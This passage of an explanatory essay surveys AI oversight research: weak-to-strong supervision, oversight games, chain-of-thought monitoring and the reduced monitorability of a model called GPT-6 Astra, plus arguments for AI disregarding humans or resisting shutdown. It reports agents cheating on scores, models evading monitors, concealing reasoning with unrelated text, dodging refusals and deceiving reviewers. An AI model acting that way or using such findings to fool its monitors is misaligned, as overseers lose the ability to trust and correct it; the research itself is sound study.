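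*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports a similar effect of size with a different method. The method compares a small model before and after alignment training, then generates text by favouring the words that training made more likely. A larger model learns from this text, which should pass on what the small model learned about good answers and fewer of its general weaknesses. On two tests of following instructions, this raised the average score of a larger model with 7 billion parameters from 35.2 to 52.7. Several older methods lowered the same model's score. Its average fell to 23.4, for example, when it was trained to copy the answers the small model gave before alignment training.

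Students in these experiments improved more when the supervisor was closer to them in size. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Larger students also seemed to gain more, since a 3-billion supervisor improved a 7-billion student more than a 1.5-billion supervisor improved a 3-billion student. This comparison changes both the supervisor and the student, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the student.

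If both patterns are real, they have opposite effects when people supervise AI. Human ability changes slowly, so each improvement in AI makes the student stronger and widens the gap between it and its supervisor. A stronger student may need less help to work out what its supervisor meant, but a supervisor who is further behind gives worse help. These experiments are too small to show which effect would be larger when the student is far more capable than its supervisor.

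### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

A supervisor can also fail because the material is new to it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different kind of machine. To imitate this, they trained a weak model on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs degraded in one of 19 ways, such as blurring. A stronger model learned from those labels.

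The student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, though the same procedure had produced a student that beat its supervisor on ordinary photographs. The students' earlier success may therefore have depended on their supervisors working with familiar material. This matters for alignment because the supervisors of an AI that goes beyond human knowledge would by definition be working with unfamiliar material.

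Jeon and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They used several weak supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one, starting with examples on which all the supervisors agreed. The student usually gave most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without being told which one that was. This method beat the alternatives by over 30 per cent on unfamiliar material. However, it needs supervisors who fail in different ways. If they all missed the same thing because no human had a concept for it, the student would have no better supervisor to find.

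### Oversight as a contest

In the experiments above, the student has no wish to mislead anyone. Research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker supervisors check stronger systems, also considers what happens when the stronger system works against the supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a game and rate the players as chess players are rated, with Elo scores. The formula turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

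p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, p is 1/(1 + 10), or 1/11, so the weaker player should win about 9 per cent of the time.

Each model in the study has a general rating, taken from a public site that compares chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it plays each side of a game. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, then level off once it plays perfectly. A 400-point lead in general ability could therefore mean a lead of much more or much less than 400 points in a particular game. It might mean no lead at noughts and crosses, because both models could already play perfectly.

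The experiments used four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario. The effect of greater ability varied from game to game. In Debate, judges improved with general ability but debaters did not, so the supervisor is favoured as both sides get stronger. In Backdoor Code, the side that hid the flaw improved faster than the reviewer.

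People might be able to oversee a much stronger system in stages. They would use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, and once they trusted that one, it would oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each stage is easier than overseeing the strongest system directly, but every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

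Breaking the problem into stages helps only when the supervisor starts with an advantage, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a game favours the supervisor by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the supervisor has an even chance. Adding one intermediate model creates two stages that each succeed about 76 per cent of the time, which raises the overall chance to 58 per cent. With four stages, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but the overall chance falls to 52 per cent. If the game favoured neither side, one stage would succeed 9 per cent of the time, and two stages would both succeed less than 6 per cent of the time.

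Engels and colleagues then calculated the best chance of success in their own games when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's higher success rate is not directly comparable with the other three, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win. All four rates fall further as the gap between supervisor and system grows.

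These figures are extrapolations, since the researchers ran only single-stage games and calculated the rest from the fitted ratings. The models were also playing roles assigned in their instructions, and a chatbot's popularity with users is a rough measure of its intelligence. The results support the view that a bigger gap in ability makes oversight harder, at least in these games. They don't show whether unfamiliar concepts also make it harder, because the ratings measure only how well a system plays. An AI that reasoned in a way completely foreign to humans would get the same rating as a familiar one that won equally often.

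### People supervising models

Some experiments use real people as the weaker party. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a model whose knowledge fell between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Non-experts had to get reliable answers from it without expert help, and the researchers then checked the answers. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a roughly 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult.

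People working alone answered 57 per cent of the exam questions and 49 per cent of the story questions correctly. The model alone scored at most 66 and 67 per cent. People who could chat with the model did better than either, scoring 75 and 77 per cent, although published estimates for experts are 90 per cent or more. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, and many asked it the same question in several ways to see whether its answers contradicted each other.

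The result was encouraging, but the study was small. Each task had five participants, and the researchers left out the best one because that person did better unaided than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Supervisors of a superhuman AI could not do this. The participants were also often overconfident. When their pooled vote on an exam question reached the highest level of confidence, it was still wrong about one time in five.

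Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those conversations and found a simpler explanation for part of the success. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew themselves and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes rarer as models improve.

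Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right three times out of four. People scored 55 per cent before they talked to the model and 71 per cent afterwards, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting its first answer. Reading the model's arguments for both sides made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

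The two studies reach different conclusions about how much people can add, but both concern things the participants could have learned. They could have taken a course in contract law, and even Lojban, whose grammar must have seemed very strange to most of them, was invented by humans.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

If people cannot keep up with AI systems, those systems might do some of the alignment work themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. An unsigned summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 for the agents and 0.23 for the humans, but these figures are second-hand.

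In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried the approach on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research literature, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small model with it, and check the model's scores on several tests.

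To make the scores meaningful, the researchers kept the test questions from the agents and did not let them train the small model to copy a better one. They combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which drops to zero if a method makes no progress on one of the tests. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

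For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test unknown to the agents. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they helped in almost every simulated conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour. On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

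This comparison favors the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to think of a method but could not test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues point out both problems. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, and excluded those attempts. They warn that an agent that optimizes harder for its score might hide its cheating better.

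A more important limitation for the question of a widening gap is that most of these experiments had a strong AI correcting much weaker ones, whereas people would be weaker than the superhuman AI they were correcting. Chen and colleagues reversed the roles once, by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. But the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

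The method also works only for failures that someone knows how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between knowing that we have failed to find a way to align the next AI and mistakenly believing that we have found one. The second could happen even if the agents doing the research were well-meaning. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists reasons to expect it. Training agents to satisfy reviewers leaves mainly the errors that reviewers tend to miss, and agents that share training may all make the same error, so having one check another would help less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such open-ended research.

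### Ability varies, but concepts hardly do

Most of these experiments vary how well the supervisor and the system perform a task but leave their concepts much the same. Burns and colleagues used GPT-4-family models that had the same general design and learned from the same text. The small model learned less from that text, and its concept of a correct answer was probably cruder than the large model's, but nothing in the set-up gave the large model concepts that a human could not follow.

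Burns and colleagues give two related reasons their results may be too optimistic. Their strong models were trained on a great deal of human writing, including good work on the tasks in the tests, so what they had learned may have been easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in the training text and might be harder to draw out. A future AI would also have learned a great deal about how people judge things, whereas the large models had little reason to learn how a small model makes mistakes. A future AI may therefore be more likely than GPT-4 was to copy its supervisor's errors.

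The experiments still give some evidence that training on flawed labels does not have to produce a model that copies its supervisor's mistakes. Many students answered correctly where their supervisors were wrong, although agreeing with every label would have earned them a better training score. When a student already understands the task, a rough indication of what the supervisor wants can be enough for it to do the task well.

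One test by Jeon and colleagues comes closer to varying the concepts. They trained supervisors to judge which of two answers was more helpful, then used them to label pairs that differed in how harmful they were. A clear guide to picking a lock may be both the more helpful answer and the more harmful one, so a supervisor trained only on helpfulness could wrongly label it the better answer. The supervisor lacked the concept of harm, and becoming more skilled at judging helpfulness would not have taught it that concept. Both concepts were human ones, though, and both were presumably in the strong model's training data. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did face ideas missing from human play, but they were learning from the system and did not have to supervise it.

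A more direct test would keep ability fixed. Researchers could take two strong students with the same ceiling on a task, one trained on human writing and the other on data that led it to form different concepts. They would give both the same weak supervisor and compare how much of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling each recovered. If the second student recovered less, its different concepts would be a likely cause, because the gap would be the same size for both. The researchers would still need correct answers to find the ceiling, so even this test could cover only questions that people know how to ask and mark.

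## Observations of frontier models: how much of their reasoning people can follow

A supervisor who cannot judge an AI's answer may still be able to examine how the AI reached it. Before they answer or act, today's most capable language models write a chain of thought, where they try out ideas, do intermediate calculations and plan their next steps. Developers use other AI models, called monitors, to read this text and flag anything suspicious. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing and why.

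Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models exploited a flaw in their training or manipulated data, they often said so in their written reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

### Why some of the reasoning has to appear as text

Nearly all frontier models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes it up through a fixed number of layers. Each layer performs calculations on the results of the layer below, and the top layer produces the next token. Nothing can travel back down during this pass, so a conclusion from the top layer can reach the bottom only if the model writes it out as text, which becomes part of the input for the next token. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore go through the text. Similarly, people multiplying two long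 numbers can do a few steps in their heads but need paper for the rest, and anyone who reads the paper can follow much of the work.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. They also expect people to be able to read it by default, since models learn to write from human text. On easier tasks, a model may tend to write down its reasoning without needing to, which is a weaker basis for monitoring. Even on hard tasks, a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings, or write down only the harmless part of its thinking. Some harmful acts, such as deleting a database with one command, need very little thought.

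Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable by grading it, just as pupils would soon write rough notes to please a teacher who marked them. Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to reward only the results of reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure.

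Korbak and colleagues describe several ways people could lose the ability to follow models' reasoning. Training that rewards only results might let the writing drift away from English, as it did in some earlier experiments, and this could hide ideas for which people have no concepts. Developers might start rewarding reasoning that is short or inoffensive. Even if they graded only the final answers, training could push the reasoning in the same direction, because the same network writes both. A new design might also let models reason at length without writing, which could hide even ordinary ideas.

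### What the text revealed before Astra

In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answers and checked how often the models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later argued that this test is too strict, because a hint can shape a model's written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the test classed as unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures.

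OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations in 24 settings. In some, the researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor had to tell whether the change had affected the model's answer. In others, experts listed the few possible ways to solve a maths problem, and the monitor had to identify which steps the model had taken. A third group tested whether the monitor could detect behaviour such as cheating on a programming task.

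The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of actual cases the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating attempts and clears 90 per cent of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest attempts.

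In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In two of its large reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in training and then changed little, but it warned that two runs could not rule out a decline with much more training. Monitors did very poorly on a test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear.

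Larger models do more calculation for each token, so more of their reasoning can happen outside the text. OpenAI trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller one that reasoned at length could nearly match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computing power overall, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The comparison is rough because OpenAI trained each model only once, but it suggests that developers can gain some monitorability by having a smaller model reason for longer.

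Another reassuring result came from OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026), which found that models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. A model that cannot change its reasoning on request probably cannot alter it to mislead a monitor either.

### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI released a model that was much better at this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that it is substantially less monitorable than earlier models, including its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

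Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. Much of the difference between the two models disappeared when their chains of thought were the same length. It remained in a few tests, including one with health questions. In that test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasons appeared to be independent of that opinion. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Monitors given everything generally did worse with Astra.

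Astra can also do far more than Sol without written reasoning. AISI tested this with competition maths problems, rated by how long people take to solve them. Sol could solve 3.6-minute problems about half the time, and Astra could do the same with 30.9-minute problems. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

Astra was also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. In one example, OpenAI asked which official people called the "masked man on the white horse", and told the models to think about something other than the question. The two older models wrote about the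 instruction and then about the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. A monitor reading that text could not have learned how Astra got the answer. But the question only required recalling a fact, so the example does not show that Astra could solve a long problem while writing about something unrelated.

AISI also found that people could generally understand what Astra did write, although its style was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. AISI expects some of these would make sense in context. It has preliminary evidence that the writing becomes harder to follow later in long tasks.

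These unclear phrases are the best evidence of a conceptual gap in the Astra tests, but the evidence is weak. "The usual" on a shopping list is unclear to a stranger even though the idea is ordinary. To show a conceptual gap, researchers would have to find phrases that stayed obscure after someone had explained the context and the abbreviations. The tests mainly show that Astra needs less written reasoning, which is a matter of capability.

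Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that the model could conceal difficult reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. The September 2026 essay *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that writing can help with a bad plan without revealing it. For example, a revolutionary who knows that the secret police read his notebook can still use it to record train times. The objection seems right, so even a task that is too hard to do without notes can leave nothing incriminating in them.

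### Greater ability or a different design

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI is less able to rely on monitoring the chain of thought. First, models now interact with people, other AIs and software tools while they reason. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate and ungraded. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

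*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds a strong correlation between how well models predict text after pretraining and how much they can later do without written reasoning. Developers pursue better prediction because it makes models generally more capable, so they would make models' reasoning harder to monitor even if none of them wanted to.

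Many outside researchers suspected another cause. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer sends each token through every layer once, while a looped one sends it through the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in without turning it into text (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*).

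Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs a block of 20 of them three times instead of once. Each token then goes through 100 layers, although the model is no larger. The model can therefore take more steps before it has to write any of them down, which weakens the argument that hard reasoning must appear as text. Developers like the technique because it saves computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less.

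Astra still writes a chain of thought, and Pachocki said publicly that the depth of its calculation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. That calmed some critics. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had called the technique possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* reports. He had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, and had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to do it. He and others were less concerned about Astra than about what would happen if OpenAI or its competitors added more loops.

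People on both sides of the dispute had co-written the 2025 paper on monitorability, which named designs of this kind as a threat (TNW, 2026). The paper's first author, Tomek Korbak, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out. He attributed the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than the architecture, and said he was deeply worried by it.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that ability cannot explain the whole fall. Based on Astra's general capabilities, its author would have expected it to manage maths problems of about 5 to 9 minutes without writing out its reasoning, but AISI measured 30.9 minutes. Reinforcement learning had also reduced earlier models' control over their reasoning, but it increased Astra's. The paper concludes that something else must have changed, and recurrent depth is one candidate. However, the expected range is an informal estimate, and training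 data may have inflated the measured figure.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) distinguished what a model can do without writing from how much it controls what it writes, which the dispute had conflated. Better text prediction and some changes of architecture improve the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. This fits OpenAI's narrower statement in September that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control. It fits less well with the broader suggestion that architecture was irrelevant. The finding is general, so it does not show how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's unwritten reasoning.

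OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that, in the study, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

What developers can do about the decline depends on its cause. They could drop a loop or change the training data, but they are unlikely to stop making models more capable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer some hope that extra training could offset the effect. Their method rewards a model when its chain of thought contains information that helps predict its eventual output. Because the method uses no monitor, it avoids teaching the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in three test models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to read. It is less clear whether it could keep up with a decline caused by growing capability.

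More recent reports suggest that the decline extends beyond Astra. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. TRT Haber's *Axios*, citing unnamed sources, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that show less of their reasoning and sometimes give reviewers false explanations.

None of this yet shows models thinking in concepts that people lack. Alex Mallen, a researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects that to come later. He thinks models that could reason privately without limit would probably learn to use concepts people fundamentally do not understand. This is somewhat plausible, because a model that never has to put its ideas into words has less reason to form ideas that words can express. But AlphaZero never wrote anything and still arrived at many human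 chess concepts, so the effect may be smaller than Mallen expects.

### Better behaved but harder to read

If alignment simply got worse as reasoning became harder to follow, Astra should have behaved worse than Sol. By OpenAI's measurements, it behaved considerably better:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Tasks with milder flags | 19.46% | 13.62% |
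| Tried to get round a warning or refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Unwanted outcomes in workplace tests, with rules on asking approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The simulated tasks came from OpenAI employees' past work with Codex, the company's programming agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had both models produce the next turn, while another AI model imitated the software tools they called. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and neither model received a 4. A 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

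OpenAI says that it judged misbehaviour in these tasks from the models' chains of thought, which had become less informative. Fewer flags could therefore mean less misbehaviour or less evidence of it. For example, if every flag was correct and the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious cases but only 42 per cent of Astra's, Sol's 73 flags and Astra's 34 would each represent about 81 cases. Astra's advantage would disappear if the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than about 47 per cent of its rate for Sol.

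That would be a very large drop, and the published results do not show one that large for these tasks. So Astra probably did misbehave less, but the fact that it had half as many flags does not show that its misbehaviour fell by half.

The tests with warnings and workplace software are more convincing, because an unauthorised payment or an attempt to get round a refusal is visible in the model's behaviour. OpenAI also built the warnings test after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have practised on it. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the fall in monitorability undermines the evidence from reasoning, but it does not make that particular objection to the evidence from behaviour.

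A model may still act differently when it suspects a test. In the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned this suspicion 9.6 per cent of the time and Sol's 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned it, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes suspicion of a test a less likely explanation for the difference, but OpenAI could exclude only the suspicions that the models had written down, and Astra writes less. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found suspicions in 41 to 51 per cent of its samples, depending on how much reasoning it allowed. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

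Showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained why or said how many records the comparison covered. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified, or two models from the same family may tend to miss the same things. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that readable reasoning is accurate.

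### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes trust a result without following the reasoning behind it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. Few mathematicians could read them all, but if a manuscript comes with a formal proof, people can trust its result without understanding it. A formal proof is written in a strict language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The proof could run to a million lines and use ideas that no human has ever had. If the checker accepts it, the theorem is true, provided that the checker and its axioms are sound.

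People still have to understand the theorem. Suppose someone wants a proof of the unsolved conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, there would be an easy, valid proof of the wrong statement, and the checker would accept it. A mathematician can guard against this by reading the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

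People can sometimes trust an AI's work without following its thinking. In mathematics, they can check a proof however strange the AI's ideas are, as long as those ideas stay in the proof and the theorem is stated in terms people know. The same can work outside mathematics when people can say exactly what they want. For instance, engineers can prove that a program never writes to certain files, regardless of who or what wrote the program.

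No comparable statement exists for human values. The hospital that wants a shorter waiting list could specify that no patient should wait more than six weeks, and a program could check this against the records. But the program would miss patients whom the AI had frightened into withdrawing, unless somebody had added a rule against that. Nobody could write every such rule in advance, so people would also need some idea of what the AI was doing and why. Its written reasoning has been one of the few ways to find out.

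## The argument that an AI would disregard humans or treat them as obstacles

People could live alongside an AI whose thinking they could not follow, as long as they were sure it would not harm them. Two arguments, both older than today's language models, give reasons to think it might harm them, one being that it would disregard people and the other that it would treat them as obstacles. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use both in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would be fatal to humanity.

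### How an AI could harm people without meaning to

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He expects any sufficiently advanced AI to develop certain tendencies, which he calls drives, unless its designers explicitly counteract them. One is to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that used up the Earth to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Such an AI would harm people without being hostile to them, because it would use up the planet they live on.

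The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what goals a very intelligent AI might have. A final goal is something an agent seeks for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it seeks because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Combined with Omohundro's point about resources, this gives the argument from disregard:

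1. A highly capable AI could have almost any final goal.
2. Most of the goals it might have give no weight to human welfare.
3. An AI can pursue almost any goal better with more energy, material and space.
4. People need some of the same energy, material and space to live.
5. So a capable enough AI would probably use what people need, unless something stopped it.

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, but the argument also needs a claim about which are likely. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his later book, notes that he supposes only that an AI *could* have final goals that are stable and overwhelming. Few people have a goal like that. Even a novelist devoted to her work may put a book aside for a year to look after a sick parent. An AI with many competing goals might pursue resources just as inconsistently.

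Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dangerous goals are likely. Joe Carlsmith restates their case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, his reply to their book. They argue that training may leave an AI with a tangle of inhuman drives, and they compare training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People ended up wanting sex and calories, and once they had the technology, they invented condoms and ice cream. An AI's drives could likewise lead to outcomes its developers never intended once it had new options. The world it most wanted would then have almost no value to humans, and a superintelligent AI could bring that world about.

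An AI with a modest goal, such as making one cup of coffee, might not need many resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI will have a huge mix of preferences, at least one of which is likely to be open-ended. For example, if each of 20 preferences independently had a one in ten chance of being open-ended, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one was. They add that an AI could always use more resources to make its success slightly more reliable.

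Carlsmith doubts that an AI must have so many different preferences, since it might care only about some odd version of its training reward. That would not be very reassuring, because a desire for reward could easily be open-ended too. His better objection is that an AI can see some benefit in taking over the world and still decide against it, just as most people would like more money but do not rob banks.

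### How much concern would be enough

Some people hope that an AI would spare humanity if it cared about people even slightly. A small example shows what this depends on. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, spends r of them on its own goal and leaves h to humans. It chooses the split that maximises

r + w√h

where w measures how much it cares about people. Because of the square root, each extra unit left to people matters less to the AI than the one before. Leaving one more unit costs the AI one point of its own goal and gains it about w/(2√h) points, so it stops when w/(2√h) equals 1. That gives

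h = w²/4

An AI with a w of 0 leaves people nothing, one with a w of 2 leaves them 1 unit, and one with a w of 10 leaves them 25 units.

If people need 5 units to survive, an AI with a w of 2 would let them die even though it cares about them. It would need a w of about 4.5 to keep them alive. But people might need far less. If the 100 units were all the light of the Sun, the Earth's share would be about half a billionth of the total, and a w of less than 0.0005 would be enough for the AI to leave that share alone. Slight concern could therefore protect people from an AI that had spread through the solar system. It would protect them less well from an AI still confined to the Earth, because the nearest power stations and farmland are the ones people use.

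The square root may also overstate the AI's generosity. If the AI maximised r + wh instead, it would leave people nothing whenever w was below 1. An AI that valued a unit left to people at nine tenths of a unit spent on itself would still keep all 100. Nobody knows what form an AI's concern for people would take, if it had any.

People might also dislike what the AI did with their share. The LessWrong discussion *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* presents a scenario in which humans arrive among weaker creatures they have no reason to kill. One creature hopes the humans care just enough to leave the creatures a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another fears that the humans will have strong opinions about how the creatures should live, and will remake their society in a way the creatures would find about as bad as death.

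A difference between human and AI concepts affects the argument from disregard because it can make an AI's concern for people dangerous, though it adds nothing to the danger from a wholly indifferent AI. In the example, h stands for whatever the AI counts as good for people. An AI with a w of 0 devotes nothing to human welfare, so it makes no difference how well it understands the idea. An AI with a w of 10 devotes 25 units to it. If the AI's nearest concept to welfare were the absence of distress, it might use those units to keep everyone sedated, and people would have been better off if it had cared less.

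### How people become obstacles

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses why this could be difficult. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had earlier explained that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that fetches coffee may avoid being switched off because it recognizes that it can't deliver coffee without power, even if it has no fear of death.

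Omohundro lists self-protection among his drives, and Bostrom generalises the point in his instrumental convergence thesis. Sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help with nearly everything. The argument from conflict then runs:

1. An AI has a final goal that it has not yet reached.
2. It would be less likely to reach the goal if people switched it off, gave it a different goal or took back its resources.
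3. People are able to do these things, and might.
4. The AI can prevent them at a cost smaller than the loss it expects.
5. So the AI has good reason to prevent them, almost whatever its goal is.

The two arguments apply to people in different positions. People who cannot affect an AI are not obstacles to it, but its disregard could still deprive them of what they need to live. Greater capability could therefore make conflict less likely, because people could not threaten a sufficiently capable AI. The risk of conflict would be highest while people could still stop the AI and it had some chance of stopping them first.

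Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that preventing interference would have almost no downside for the AI. He says an AI's choice depends on how much it wants extra power, how satisfied it would be without it, how much it would mind failing, and how averse it is to the methods it would have to use. Suppose an AI values the best outcome it can get under human control at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It would try only if it thought its chance of success was above 90 per cent. If it also disliked the necessary deception enough to take 20 points off the value of a takeover, it would not try even if it were certain to succeed.

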